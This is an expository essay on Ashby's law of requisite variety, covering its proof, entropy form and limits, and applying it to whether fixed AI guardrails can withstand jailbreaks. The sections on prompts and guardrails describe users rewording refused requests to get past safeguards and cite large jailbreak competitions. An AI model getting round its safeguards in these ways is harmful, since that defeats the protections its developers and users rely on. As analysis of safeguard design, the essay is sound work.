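# Ashby's law of requisite variety and the limits of fixed safety rules

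## What Ashby meant by regulation and variety

The law of requisite variety is a theorem in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published it in 1956. A regulator is anything that keeps a system in good order while outside events disturb it. Ashby's examples were thermostats, automatic pilots and living bodies. Under the law, a regulator can reduce the variety of outcomes only as far as its own variety of responses allows. Today people often cite the law in arguments about the safety of artificial intelligence to claim that no fixed set of safety rules can hold.

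A hypothetical company runs a chatbot under forty written rules, such as no help with malware and no recipes for illicit drugs. A user asks for malware and rewords the request after each refusal. The user can always write another version, while the forty rules stay the same. In June 2026, NIST, the US government's standards institute, announced a proof about rules of this kind and described the number of ways to hide harmful intent in plain sight as "effectively limitless".

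Forty rules have to cover an endless supply of sentences, so they seem bound to fail eventually. Whether Ashby's law is the reason, as it appears to be, depends on what counts as variety and what the rules are meant to hold steady. Ashby was exact about both, though he had hospital patients in mind.

### A psychiatrist's theory of machines

Ashby (1903–1972) studied zoology at Cambridge and medicine in London. His short *Autobiography* (1972) lists his posts as clinical psychiatrist from 1930, research pathologist at a hospital in Northampton from 1936, director of research at Barnwood House, a mental hospital in Gloucester, from 1947, and finally professor at the University of Illinois. He took up cybernetics as a private hobby. In May 1928, as a medical student, he started a journal, which his daughter Jill Ashby's *Biography* describes as a retreat where he could daydream about the brain.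 When he stopped, a few months before his death, it ran to over 7,000 pages in 25 volumes, according to the British Library's *Pioneering cybernetics* (2016).

Ashby's journal also shows when he developed the law. Jill Ashby reports that he noted the need for variety in October 1952, and by February 1953 he had a proof. On Christmas Eve 1952, he decided to write an introduction to cybernetics for outsiders.

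Ashby (1956) wrote *An Introduction to Cybernetics* for physiologists, psychologists and sociologists who had avoided the subject because they thought it required electronics and advanced mathematics. The book requires only elementary algebra. He wrote in the preface that his purpose was to find the principles one must follow in trying "to restore normal function to a sick organism", by which he meant a human patient.

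Throughout the book, Ashby asks for everything a machine or an animal could do, and then why it does only some of those things. For example, a physiologist can explain where a rabbit's egg gets the energy to grow. Ashby takes the energy for granted and asks why the egg becomes a rabbit when the available energy would also allow it to become a fish.

### Disturbance, regulator, outcome

Ashby's account of regulation starts with a cat chasing a mouse. The mouse can be in many states, which differ in its posture, the direction of its head, or whether it has one ear or two. It is alive in all of these but not in some others, such as being in four separate pieces. Ashby lists every possible state as $M_1, \dots, M_n$ and labels the first $k$ "living mouse". He treats the cat as an operation $C$ that changes the mouse's state. A mouse that starts in state $M_i$ survives if $C(M_i)$ is among the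 first $k$. If the mouse is skilled enough to always survive, $C$ never takes it out of these $k$ states.

Nothing here depends on mice. The general scheme needs four terms.

- A *disturbance* (D) is whatever acts on a system and threatens to push it out of its acceptable states.
- The *regulator* (R) is the part that responds to disturbances so as to keep outcomes acceptable.
- The *outcome* (E) is the result that a disturbance and a response produce together.
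- The *acceptable set*, for which Ashby uses the Greek letter η, contains the outcomes that count as success.

In a thermostatically controlled water bath, the outcome is the water temperature, and the acceptable set might run from 36 to 37 °C. The heating control is the regulator, and disturbances include cold draughts and cold objects dropped into the water. For an automatic pilot, the outcome has three components (yaw, pitch and roll), and disturbances include gusts of wind and passengers walking about the cabin. Ashby uses the term *essential variables* for quantities, such as blood volume, that must stay within limits for an organism to live.

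In Ashby's account, a disturbance occurs, the regulator responds, and "the hard external world" determines the outcome. The regulator cannot change how the world does this, but somebody has to decide which outcomes are acceptable. Ashby says we restrict the words "living mouse" to certain states because it is practical and convenient to do so. Hardly anyone will dispute which states those are, but it is much harder for a company to say which answers from a chatbot are acceptable.

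### Counting variety

The *variety* of a set is the number of distinguishable elements in it. Ashby gives the row c, b, c, a, c, c, a, b, c, b, b, a, which has twelve entries but only three different letters, so its variety is three.

A set's variety can depend on who observes it. A semaphore with two arms, each of which can stand in any of eight positions, has 64 combinations. From a distance, an observer cannot tell one arm from the other, so "left arm up, right arm down" looks the same as the reverse, and only 36 distinct signals remain. Ashby concludes that one may have to specify the observer and their powers of discrimination before a set has a definite variety. Similarly, a program that compares letters would count two requests that differ only in wording as two elements, while a reader who goes by the meaning would count them as one.

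It is often more convenient to measure variety in *bits*, using the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities. Two possibilities make 1 bit, eight make 3 bits, and a pack of 52 cards has 5.7 bits. When choices are independent, the numbers of possibilities multiply and the bits add. In one of Ashby's exercises, a farmer can distinguish eight breeds of chick but not their sex, while his wife can distinguish only their sex. He has 3 bits and she has 1, so together they have 4 bits, or sixteen classes of chick. A letter of the alphabet carries 4.7 bits, so a block of five letters carries 23.5, which corresponds to nearly twelve million different blocks.

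Ashby says there is a *constraint* when the variety that actually occurs is smaller than it could have been. British traffic lights have three lamps, each lit or unlit, which would allow eight patterns (3 bits), but they show only four (2 bits). Constraints matter to him because someone who knows of one can usually exploit it. An anti-aircraft gunner can predict where a plane will be and aim ahead of it only because planes cannot jump from one point in the sky to another.

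In one of Ashby's examples, a prisoner's wife asks to send her husband a cup of coffee, and the warder suspects that the couple have agreed on a code. She might signal by whether the coffee has sugar in it, so he adds plenty of sugar and tells the prisoner that he has done so. The spoon might also be a signal, so he takes it away. Each step leaves only one possibility, and a set with one element has a variety of 0 bits, so it can carry no message. The warder can block the message without breaking the code, but he has to think of every feature of a cup of coffee that could vary, and the example ends while he is still doing so.

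### The two water baths

The concept of variety can be used to explain what makes one regulator better than another. Ashby imagines choosing which of two water baths to buy. He tests each for a day against similar disturbances and then looks at the temperature records. From bath A's record, he can tell what heat and cold reached it during the day. He chooses bath B because its record gives him no idea what disturbances it faced.

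An air conditioner is failing if a person in the room with the blinds drawn can tell from the room's warmth that the day is getting hot. Similarly, passengers on a well-piloted plane should not be able to feel whether the air is gusty. In both cases, conditions outside vary widely, but a good regulator keeps conditions inside almost constant. Ashby therefore describes a good regulator as one that blocks the flow of variety from the disturbances to the essential variables. He treats this as equivalent to blocking the flow of information, since someone who sees only a constant temperature can learn nothing from it about the weather outside.

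Ashby requires a regulator to keep a variable within a narrow range, and that range must be the right one. A bath that stayed at exactly 20 °C all day would show no effect from draughts, but it would be no use to someone who needs 36 °C.

### The shell and the parry

Ashby describes two extremes in how a regulator can block a disturbance. One is the tortoise's shell, which takes many kinds of bites and blows and lets almost none of their effect reach the soft tissue underneath. Tree bark, seal blubber and the human skull work the same way. A shell needs no information about the attack, because it does the same thing whatever the attack is.

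At the other extreme, Ashby puts a fencer who fights a deadly duel without armour and relies on parrying. The fencer's moves must depend on his opponent's, so he has to watch closely, learn what is coming, and have a response ready that is as complex and mobile as the attack. If he succeeds, his blood volume at the end is about the same as if there had been no duel, though he has moved about and knows he has been fighting. Ashby allows information to flow freely to non-essential variables like these, as long as the difference between "duel" and "no duel" does not reach the essential ones.

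The higher animals rely mostly on the fencer's method, and Ashby says they developed nervous systems for that purpose. The remaining chapters of his book, including the one that contains the law, are about this method.

### Prompts, guardrails and jailbreaks

A *language model* is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text. The user's text is the *prompt*. The developer usually puts its own instructions before the prompt, and NIST (2025) calls these the *system prompt* in a glossary of attacks on machine learning.

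*Guardrails* are constraints that developers build into a system to stop it from producing output they have forbidden. Apostol Vassilev, the NIST scientist who wrote the proof announced in 2026, lists several kinds in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025). Developers can clean the training data, screen prompts for signs of an attack, or tune the model to decline certain requests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares guardrails to a two-way filter between user and model that can check both prompts and responses.

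NIST defines a *jailbreak* as an attack in which a system's own user writes prompts to get around restrictions on what the model may produce. Jailbreaks remain common. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a large competition that produced more than 60,000 successful exploits against 19 commercial AI systems as evidence that experts can still consistently get past the safeguards. It also reports that developers have made this significantly harder.

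In Ashby's terms, the prompt is the disturbance, the guardrail is the regulator, and the outcome is the system's final output. An *adversarial input* is a disturbance from someone who wants the safeguard to fail. Unlike a cold draught, such a person can try again by another route, as the cat and the fencer's opponent do. A guardrail that reads each prompt and then blocks or passes it works like the fencer, however rigid its rules, because its response depends on what has just arrived. In the simplest case, blocking and passing are its only responses. A chatbot with no connection to the company's customer records is closer to a shell, because no prompt can make it fetch them.

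The acceptable set has two requirements here, as it did for the water bath. For Vassilev, an aligned system processes acceptable prompts and blocks undesirable ones. A chatbot that refused everything would be worthless, but it would pass the test of the flat record perfectly, because nobody could tell from its replies who had been attacking it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* names both errors: under-enforcement, which lets harmful behaviour through, and over-enforcement, which obstructs legitimate use.

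Three more words in the argument about the forty rules need defining. A safeguard is *finite* if someone could finish writing out its complete description. The forty rules are finite, and so is a trained classifier (a program that sorts texts into allowed and forbidden) with ten billion numbers inside it. A finite description can still cover infinitely many cases. For example, the rule "Refuse every message that contains a digit" is short, but nobody could finish listing the messages it stops.

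A safeguard is *fixed* if its description stays the same while the adversary works on it. A company that retrains its classifier every month has a new fixed safeguard each month. *Rulebook* here means any safeguard that is both fixed and finite, whether it consists of written rules, a list of banned patterns or a classifier that no one updates any more.

The adversary's possible inputs are *open-ended*, meaning that no list of them is ever complete, because any text can be made longer. This is an idealisation, since real systems limit the length of prompts, which makes the set of possible prompts finite. With just 26 letters and a space, there are about $10^{143}$ texts of a hundred characters, a variety of some 475 bits. No company could check them one by one, so in practice the set may as well be infinite. In a proof the difference can matter a great deal, because a complete table of correct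 verdicts exists for a finite set of prompts, even if no one could write it down.

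## The 1956 theorem, its proof and its assumptions

In chapter 11 of *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby explains how much variety a regulator needs, whether it is a set of forty rules facing $10^{143}$ possible prompts or any other kind. He first asks readers to forget about regulation and watch two players, D and R, play a game.

### A game on a table

Both players can see this table:

| | α | β | γ |
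|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | b | a | c |
| **2** | a | c | b |
| **3** | c | b | a |

D moves first and picks a row. R, who knows which row it is, then picks a column. The outcome is the letter where the two cross, and R wins if it is an a. R can win every time by playing β against 1, α against 2 and γ against 3. R could also force a b every time, or a c, so Ashby says R has complete control of the outcome.

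His next table, with its first two columns swapped, has five rows and four columns:

| | α | β | γ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | d | b | a | a |
| **2** | d | a | a | d |
| **3** | a | d | a | a |
| **4** | b | d | a | b |
| **5** | a | d | b | d |

R can still get an a every time, or a d every time. But R cannot always get a b, because rows 2 and 3 have none, and can never get a c, because there is none in the table.

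Column γ has an a in each of its first four rows. If D never plays row 5, R can play γ every time without looking at D's move. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler in a similar position expects one of three guests but does not know which. Mr. A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs. B only gin or brandy, and Mr. C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. Gin and sherry are enough for all three possible guests, because sherry suits both men.

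Ashby wants to know what R needs without this sort of help, so he considers only tables in which no column repeats an outcome. On such a table, if R always makes the same move, each of D's moves leads to a different outcome.

### Nine rows and three columns

This is Ashby's example of such a table, with the columns in a different order:

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | k | f | f |
| **2** | f | k | e |
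| **3** | a | m | k |
| **4** | b | b | b |
| **5** | c | c | q |
| **6** | m | h | h |
| **7** | d | j | d |
| **8** | j | a | p |
| **9** | h | l | n |

R must choose one reply to each of D's nine moves. Ashby proves that, whatever replies R chooses, at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes remain possible. In general, if a table has $r$ rows and $c$ columns and no column repeats an outcome, at least $r/c$ different outcomes remain possible. The proof takes four steps.

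1. R's replies mark one cell in each row, which makes $r$ marked cells.
2. Any given outcome occurs at most once in each column, so it occurs at most $c$ times in the whole table. R can therefore have marked it at most $c$ times.
3. If the marked cells contain $n$ different outcomes, there are at most $n \times c$ marked cells.
4. There are $r$ marked cells, so $n \times c \geq r$, and $n \geq r/c$.

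Ashby makes the same argument row by row. R can mark the letter k in row 1, but has to switch to a new column to get k again in row 2, and to another in row 3. By row 4, R has used every column, so that row must produce a second outcome.

In this table, R cannot reduce the number of distinct outcomes to three. Row 4 gives b whatever R does. Row 1 gives only f or k, row 5 only c or q, row 6 only h or m, and row 7 only j or d. No letter appears in two of these five rows, so R cannot keep the number of outcomes below five. R can achieve five, because each of the nine rows contains at least one of k, b, c, h and j.

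In other tables of the same size, R can limit the outcomes to three. One such table stacks three copies of the first game, with the letters a, b and c in the top copy, d, e and f in the middle, and g, h and i at the bottom. R can then limit the outcomes to a, d and g.

Measured in bits, division becomes subtraction. If $V_D$, $V_R$ and $V_O$ are the varieties of D's moves, R's moves and the outcomes, then

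$$V_O \geq V_D - V_R.$$

This is the law of requisite variety. Nine rows have 3.17 bits of variety and three columns have 1.58, so at least 1.58 bits, or three outcomes, remain. If D's variety is fixed, R can lower this minimum only by having more moves. In Ashby's words, "only variety in R can force down the variety due to D". His simplest example is a press photographer with twenty subjects that differ in light and distance. The camera needs at least twenty settings if all the negatives are to come out equally dense and sharp.

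The plain-text copy of the book that circulates online prints > in place of ≥. The law would be false with a strict inequality, because in the first game $V_D$ and $V_R$ are both 1.58 bits and R brings $V_O$ down to exactly 0.

### What the world absorbs by itself

Real disturbances often have the same effect even when nobody responds to them. Ashby allows for this by letting each outcome occur $k$ times in a column, where $k$ is now a number and not a letter in the table. An outcome can then occur up to $k \times c$ times in the whole table. The rest of the proof is unchanged and gives at least $r/(kc)$ outcomes, or in bits

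$$V_O \geq V_D - \log_2 k - V_R.$$

The book has "log $V_R$" in the last term, which is a slip, since $V_R$ is already a logarithm.

Suppose there are twelve disturbances and each outcome occurs three times in every column. If R never changes its move, four outcomes are possible. With two moves, R might reduce the number of outcomes to two, and with four moves, to one.

The tortoise's shell is the extreme case, where $k$ equals the number of bites and the tortoise needs no variety of response. Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn call this effect buffering and write it as a constant $K$ in *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online cybernetics encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica Web. In the counting version, $K = \log_2 k$.

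### From counts to entropies

The counting version treats all disturbances alike, although a water bath may meet a draught every hour and a dropped spoon once a year. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), measured uncertainty in a way that takes frequency into account. If a variable $X$ takes its values with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, its *entropy* is

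$$H(X) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

When all values are equally likely, entropy equals the variety in bits. Four equally likely disturbances have an entropy of 2 bits. If their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits. The *conditional entropy* $H(X|Y)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains for someone who knows $Y$.

Ashby proves the law again in these terms, writing E for the outcome. He needs a condition to replace the one about columns:

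$$H(E|R) \geq H(D|R) - K.$$

In words, when R's move is known, the uncertainty about the outcome is at least the uncertainty about the disturbance minus $K$. The tables above satisfy this with $K = \log_2 k$, because someone who knows the column and the outcome can narrow the disturbance down to at most $k$ rows, which leaves at most $\log_2 k$ bits of uncertainty.

The proof also uses two general facts about entropy. Knowing R's move cannot, on average, make the outcome more uncertain, so $H(E) \geq H(E|R)$. And the uncertainty of the pair (D, R) is the same whichever of the two one learns first, so $H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R)$. Together these give

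$$H(E) \;\geq\; H(E|R) \;\geq\; H(D|R) - K \;=\; H(D) + H(R|D) - H(R) - K.$$

If D's move completely determines R's, then $H(R|D) = 0$. Otherwise it is positive, which only raises the minimum. Either way,

$$H(E) \geq H(D) - H(R) - K.$$

(Anyone who follows this in the online copy will find two more misprints at the end of the proof, $H(E|R)$ in place of $H(E)$ and then $H(E|D)$ in place of $H(R|D)$.)

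The longer expression, with $H(R|D)$, is more informative to a designer than the short one. The difference $H(R) - H(R|D)$ is the *mutual information* between R and D, or how much R's moves reveal about D's. *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso, 2015) describes it as the information the regulator can use to steer the system. If R has eight replies and chooses among them by rolling an eight-sided die, it has 3 bits of variety but no mutual information with D. The minimum is then as high as if R had done nothing.

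Entropies are averages over many plays, so they can hide a rare failure. A disturbance that occurs once in a thousand plays adds about a hundredth of a bit to $H(D)$, but it takes up a whole row of the table. Girolami and colleagues point out that the entropy reading assumes many independent repetitions, and that single or linked runs require the original count. The count also seems the better guide when D is an opponent, since a fencer who cannot parry one particular thrust is vulnerable to any opponent who tries it, even if most never do.

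### Shannon's correction channel

Ashby found the law before he noticed its connection to Shannon's Theorem 10, as he recalls in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958, reprinted by Springer in 1991). Shannon's theorem is about repairing a message that noise has damaged.

Suppose a line carries 0s and 1s equally often and gets one symbol in a hundred wrong. Ashby repeats Shannon's calculation of the receiver's remaining uncertainty about what was sent, which is 0.081 bits per symbol. According to the theorem, as quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Shannon's Tenth Theorem*, a second channel that carries only corrections can correct "all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors" if its capacity equals this uncertainty, but not if its capacity is smaller. A thousand symbols contain about ten errors, but correcting them takes about 81 bits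 because the corrections have to identify which symbols are wrong.

In Ashby's version, the noise is the disturbance and the correction channel is the regulator, R. The message is "no change", which has an entropy of zero. He concludes that R's capacity as a regulator cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication.

One of his exercises applies this to a general who faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general gets his intelligence through ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. Together they deliver 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the enemy's ten million. Even with perfect intelligence, he can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders in a twelve-hour day. Either limit alone makes complete regulation impossible, however good his judgement is.

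The cyberneticist Klaus Krippendorff, in a definition reproduced in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Tenth Theorem of Information Theory*, calls the theorem an "isomorph" of Ashby's law. This slightly overstates the similarity, because Theorem 10 also guarantees success when the correction channel is large enough, and Ashby's law does not. A receiver who learns which symbol is wrong can always change it, but a regulator may know exactly which disturbance has arrived and have no move that helps.

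Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd later proved a similar bound for control systems in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000). For each bit of information a controller gathers about a system's state, it can remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what it could remove without observing the state. In their example, a system is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1, and a controller can either leave the state alone or flip it. The controller cannot reduce the uncertainty without observing the state. If it observes the state, it can flip 1s and leave 0s, so that the system always ends in 0. The controller has then used one bit of information to remove one bit of uncertainty.

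The uncertainty a controller can remove without observing the system's state corresponds to Ashby's $K$. In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd note that an action which sends both states to 0 would need no information about the current state. They also consider a faulty sensor. If it misreads the state a tenth of the time, the system ends in the wrong state a tenth of the time, leaving 0.47 bits of uncertainty.

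### What the proof assumes

The theorem assumes that R sees D's move before replying. In his next chapter, Ashby says that the disturbance threatens first, then R responds, and then the two together produce the outcome. A mouse follows this order when it reaches its hole before the cat's claws strike. If R cannot finish acting before the outcome begins to take shape, this kind of regulation is impossible. The assumption favours R, because a player who cannot see the other's move does no better than one who can. The minimum therefore still holds without the assumption.

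The table is also fixed. R chooses a column but cannot change the entries. An engineer who insulates the water bath changes the table, which makes regulation easier without giving the heating control more moves.

Ashby shows that a single disturbance or response can have many parts. A cyclist dealing with traffic and gusts at the same time faces one compound disturbance. For a railway signalman, the disturbance is the whole pattern of trains arriving in his section, and his response is a pattern of signals and points. If variations in the mains voltage interfere with a machine, one can redraw the boundary to include the voltage in D. Combining the parts this way doesn't make the regulator's job easier, because D has more components and R needs a more complex response.

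Ashby's condition on columns means that when R's response is fixed, different disturbances produce different outcomes. The $k$ version requires only some of this variation to reach the outcome, but using it requires knowing how large $k$ can be. If $k$ had no limit, a single column could contain the same outcome in every row, and the law would set no minimum beyond one outcome.

Finally, the count treats all differences as equal. If a thermometer reads in tenths of a degree, 37.1 °C and 90 °C both count as one outcome other than 37.0 °C. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) criticises the law on this point. Ashby had no concept of scale, so in his scheme every different environment calls for a different action. The paper argues that a small amount of information can still be useful if it concerns the scale that matters. The bath's owner can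 partly avoid the problem by accepting anything from 36 to 37 °C, but all the failures still count the same.

### Why enough variety may not be enough

The law implies a limit on how many disturbances a regulator can handle. Suppose $m$ outcomes are acceptable and each occurs at most $k$ times in each of the table's $c$ columns. The table then has at most $kcm$ acceptable cells. R can handle a disturbance only if that disturbance's row contains an acceptable cell, so R can handle at most $kcm$ disturbances and fails against any others.

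For example, suppose there are a hundred disturbances, forty responses and one acceptable outcome, and no outcome repeats within a column. At least sixty disturbances will then lead to unacceptable outcomes, however the responses are chosen. The other forty may still be perfectly controlled, so the failure that the law guarantees may be only partial.

Under the law, having enough responses is necessary for perfect regulation but does not guarantee it. A regulator with a hundred responses has enough, but it may still fail.

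R may choose badly. In the first game, a player who answers 1, 2 and 3 with α, β and γ gets b, c and a. This player sees every move and uses all three replies, but the outcome still varies as much as D's moves do. A player who answers with α, γ and β keeps the outcome constant, but at b instead of the target a, like the water bath that stays at 20 °C.

The responses may also have no effect. If the three columns of a table are identical, having three moves is no better than having one. Ashby mentions a ship whose wheel can order fifty rudder positions, and elsewhere lists a stuck rudder among the ways regulation breaks down. If the rudder is stuck, the helmsman can still turn the wheel to all fifty positions, but doing so doesn't steer the ship.

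### Is the law trivial?

Ashby admits that in its elementary forms the law is "intuitively obvious and hardly deserving statement". He also says that it "owes nothing to experiment". It is a fact about how one can arrange letters in a rectangular table, and he compares it to the fact that four objects can form a square while three cannot. No new device or electronic circuit could overturn it, and we can use experiments only to find out which table we have.

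Dewhurst goes further in *The Status of Requisite Variety* (1991), calling the law "a limited tautology" that is not generally applicable. He argues that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of contrary cases and may miss options when they design controllers.

A theorem can be easy to prove and still be useful. The online notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* describes the law as a very simple theorem of information theory with "truly profound consequences". Ashby himself argued that the law helps in cases too complex for unaided intuition. The general with his ten signallers is a fair example, since few people would guess that he was short by a factor of seventeen.

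Dewhurst's objection seems stronger against applications of the theorem. Ashby says that Hitler's control over Germany, in the sense of regulation, came to "just 1 man-power, and no more", and adds that the future must test whether this is true. Because the theorem doesn't depend on experiment, such a test could only check his description of Germany. Millions of people obeyed and informed on one another without an order for each act. One could count them as part of the regulator or as something that absorbed disturbances by itself, and the two choices would give very different answers.

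Ashby's ship example raises the same problem. The ship's telegraph can signal one of nine speeds every five seconds, and its wheel can take one of fifty positions every second, which gives about 6.3 bits per second in all. Since this is enough control in practice, Ashby asks the reader to estimate an upper limit on the disturbances that threaten the ship. But 6.3 bits per second is the limit only if the hull absorbs nothing and the ship has to hold one exact course. With a heavy hull and a wide channel, the same controls could cope with far more varied disturbances. Anyone who uses the law to argue that a regulator must fail therefore has to say what counts as a disturbance, a response and an acceptable outcome, and how much disturbance the world absorbs without the regulator.

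### The popular version and the bacterium

People often quote the law without these details, as a rule that a regulator needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. *Exploring Core and Periphery Precepts in Biological and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states it this way in its text, although its formal definition is closer to Ashby's. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also says that a system's effective variety must meet that of its environment. *Requisite Variety and the Difference that Makes a Difference*, an introduction to a reprint of one of Ashby's later papers, says that many references to the law distort it or have little to do with what he wrote.

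The popular version is correct in the special case where the world absorbs nothing ($K = 0$) and only one outcome is acceptable (so $V_O$ must be 0). Then $V_R$ must be at least $V_D$. Heylighen and Joslyn say that the popular version "does not hold in general" because it leaves out $K$. Their counterexample is a bacterium that has to find food and avoid poisons. It has only two actions, increasing or decreasing the rate of its random movements, yet these movements are normally enough to bring it somewhere favourable among many kinds of dangers and opportunities.

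The bacterium is a good counterexample to the popular version of the law, but it does not violate Ashby's inequality. Heylighen and Joslyn attribute its success to buffering, since it can reach a good place from many starting points without a separate response to each. The acceptable set is also large, because a bacterium does not need to be at one exact spot, so $V_O$ can be well above zero.

The bacterium's variety also depends on what counts as one response. It has two actions at any moment, but over twenty moments it could produce about a million sequences. Ashby warns that a machine's steps are separate from the moves of the game, and that one may treat a whole course of behaviour as a single unit. Measured over its whole search, the bacterium might have 20 bits of variety instead of 1.

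Heylighen and Joslyn still recommend that a system always maximise its internal variety, because the disturbances it might face are unlimited. This may be sensible advice, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. The bacterium manages with two responses, and extra ones help only if they change the outcome and the regulator can tell when to use them.

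## How a small regulator can hold a large system

Chapter 13 of Ashby's book is about regulators that are much smaller than the systems they face, such as an economist trying to prevent a slump. Ashby argues that the difficulty comes from the variety of disturbances, not from size itself, though a larger system usually has more ways of going wrong. If the capacity of the regulator, R, is fixed, the law puts an absolute limit on what it can achieve, "no matter how R is re-arranged internally".

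An ecologist who has reached the limit can still decide where to use his capacity. He might prevent new outbreaks of a disease and let existing ones spread, or deal with viruses and leave bacteria alone. Ashby compares this outlook to the one Ronald Fisher brought to statistics. Statisticians used to assume that a cleverer colleague could always get more information out of the same data. Fisher showed that there is a maximum, so a statistician's job is to get close to it.

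### Three ways out

In the previous section's example, a regulator with forty responses faced a hundred disturbances, only one outcome was acceptable, and at least sixty disturbances had to end in failure. Ashby lists three ways such a regulator might still succeed.

A regulator with forty responses that faces a hundred disturbances can be helped in three ways. The first is to lower the standard, which Ashby calls "somewhat trivial". If three outcomes are acceptable instead of one, forty responses could cover up to 120 disturbances, and the law no longer guarantees any failures. The second is to enlarge the regulator, for example by giving it a hundred responses. The third is to discover that the disturbances vary less than they seem to. If only forty of the hundred ever occur, forty responses may be enough.

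The third way is to find a constraint, which Ashby calls "the would-be regulator's only hope" when the other two ways are not available. This is a slight exaggeration, because the table can also be changed, as insulation does for a water bath.

Constraints can be slight or severe. Ten soldiers can line up in 3.6 million different orders. A rule that no man may stand next to someone who shares his birthday would exclude few of these, if any. A rule that no man may stand to the left of a taller one leaves a single arrangement, if all ten differ in height. Continuity, which means that a value can change only in small steps, is a stronger constraint than it looks. Ashby sets an exercise about lists of ten numbers, each 1, 2, 3 or 4. There are about a million such lists (20 bits), but only 21,892 (14.4 bits) remain if neighbouring numbers may differ by at most one.

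A constraint is less reliable against an opponent who can choose to drop it. Ashby's anti-aircraft gunner benefits from three constraints. A plane cannot jump across the sky, its design limits how it can manoeuvre, and its pilot has personal habits. A pilot who knows about the gunner can change his habits but not the other two constraints. A company whose safety rules assume that people write their requests in ordinary English is relying on a constraint much like the pilot's habits, because people can choose to write differently.

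### Four hundred disturbances and three rules

Ashby looks most closely at the constraint of repetition. A cough reflex removes one particle of dust after another, and a lifeboat goes out many times. He struggles to think of a regulator that acts only once, and settles on an observatory preparing for a supernova.

Suppose that three things can happen to a water bath. A draught cools it (a), sunshine warms it (b), or someone puts a cold object into it (c). The correct responses are α, β and γ. Over a year there may be 400 such events, and Ashby treats the whole sequence as one "Grand Disturbance". It might begin

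a, b, a, b, b, a, c, b, b, c, c, …

in which case the correct "Grand Response" begins

α, β, α, β, β, α, γ, β, β, γ, γ, …

If any event can follow any other, there are $3^{400}$ possible Grand Disturbances. This is about $7 \times 10^{190}$, or 634 bits. Full regulation requires at least as many Grand Responses. A book that listed the correct response to every possible year would need $3^{400}$ entries, which nobody could ever write down. Yet a machine with three rules gets every one of these years right:

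| Disturbance | Response |
|---|---|
| a | α |
| b | β |
| c | γ |

The machine satisfies the law of requisite variety. Over the year it can produce any sequence of 400 responses, so its variety is also $3^{400}$. Its description contains only three rules, and the same three would work for a century. One therefore cannot infer a regulator's variety from the number of rules in its description.

A finite rulebook can handle an adversary who produces endless new inputs by putting familiar parts in new orders, because a few rules about the parts can cover every possible sequence. The water bath shows this, but the example works only because each event has one correct response, whatever came before it, and because a year goes well if each event in it goes well.

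Ashby warns that one must define success for the whole separately from success in each part. Winning with one of three lottery tickets is a good result overall, but being acquitted of one of three murders is not. If a single failure makes the whole year a failure, small error rates add up. A controller that responds correctly 999 times in 1,000, with independent errors, has about a one in three chance of failing at least once in 400 events.

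A more serious problem arises when responses that are right for each part can be wrong for the whole. A pharmacist may correctly give warfarin, which prevents blood clots, to one customer and aspirin to another, but taking both can cause dangerous bleeding. A rulebook that covers each drug separately will allow the combination, however good its rules for each drug are.

The pharmacist could add rules about pairs. A hundred drugs form about $10^{30}$ combinations of all sizes but only 4,950 pairs, which is a manageable list. If every dangerous combination contains a dangerous pair, the list of pairs covers them all. Pharmacologists would have to establish whether this is true, because it can't be determined by counting combinations.

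A small rulebook can sometimes work even when every part of a system affects the rest. A child adding two long numbers who reaches a column with 5 and 5 needs to know whether there is a carry before writing 0 or 1. The carry depends on all the digits further right, but it is always 0 or 1. A table of 200 entries (ten digits by ten digits, with and without a carry) is therefore enough to add numbers of any length.

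Matching brackets in a formula is harder. A machine with a fixed amount of memory will fail on some formulas, because it has to track how many brackets are still open and that number has no limit. A short program with a counter that can grow will handle them all. So a rulebook fails on combinations of parts when the parts interact in ways that its rules and memory cannot track.

### Design as selection

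Someone has to give the water bath its three rules. Ashby asks how much a designer contributes by doing this, and he uses "design" broadly enough to say that genes design a heart and a programmer designs the behaviour of a computer. In each case, many machines were possible at the start and only one remains at the end.

He therefore treats design as communication from the maker to the thing made. He suggests imagining that the designer must give all the instructions by telephone. To reduce $N$ possible machines to one, the designer must send $\log_2 N$ bits. If the bath's controller can give any of three responses to each of three disturbances, there are 27 possible sets of rules, and selecting the right one takes 4.75 bits. The resulting machine then makes the equivalent of a 634-bit selection every year.

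By Ashby's measure, a buyer who chooses one of three radios makes a selection of 1.58 bits. So does an engineer who chooses one of three circuits for a new radio, or an owner who sets a switch with three positions.

The amount of design in a stamp or a rulebook can be measured only against a specified set of alternatives. In one of Ashby's exercises, a penny stamp is made of 15,000 dots, each with one of ten possible intensities. Someone who chose every dot would have to supply about 50,000 bits. If the Queen instead picks the design from three that artists have submitted, she supplies 1.58 bits, though the stamp is the same.

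A selection can also take a very long time. Ashby imagines looking for one particular atom in the visible universe, which he estimates to contain about $10^{73}$. Checking a million atoms a second would take about $10^{57}$ centuries. But the search would take just over four minutes if each second we could find out which half of the remaining atoms contains the right one.

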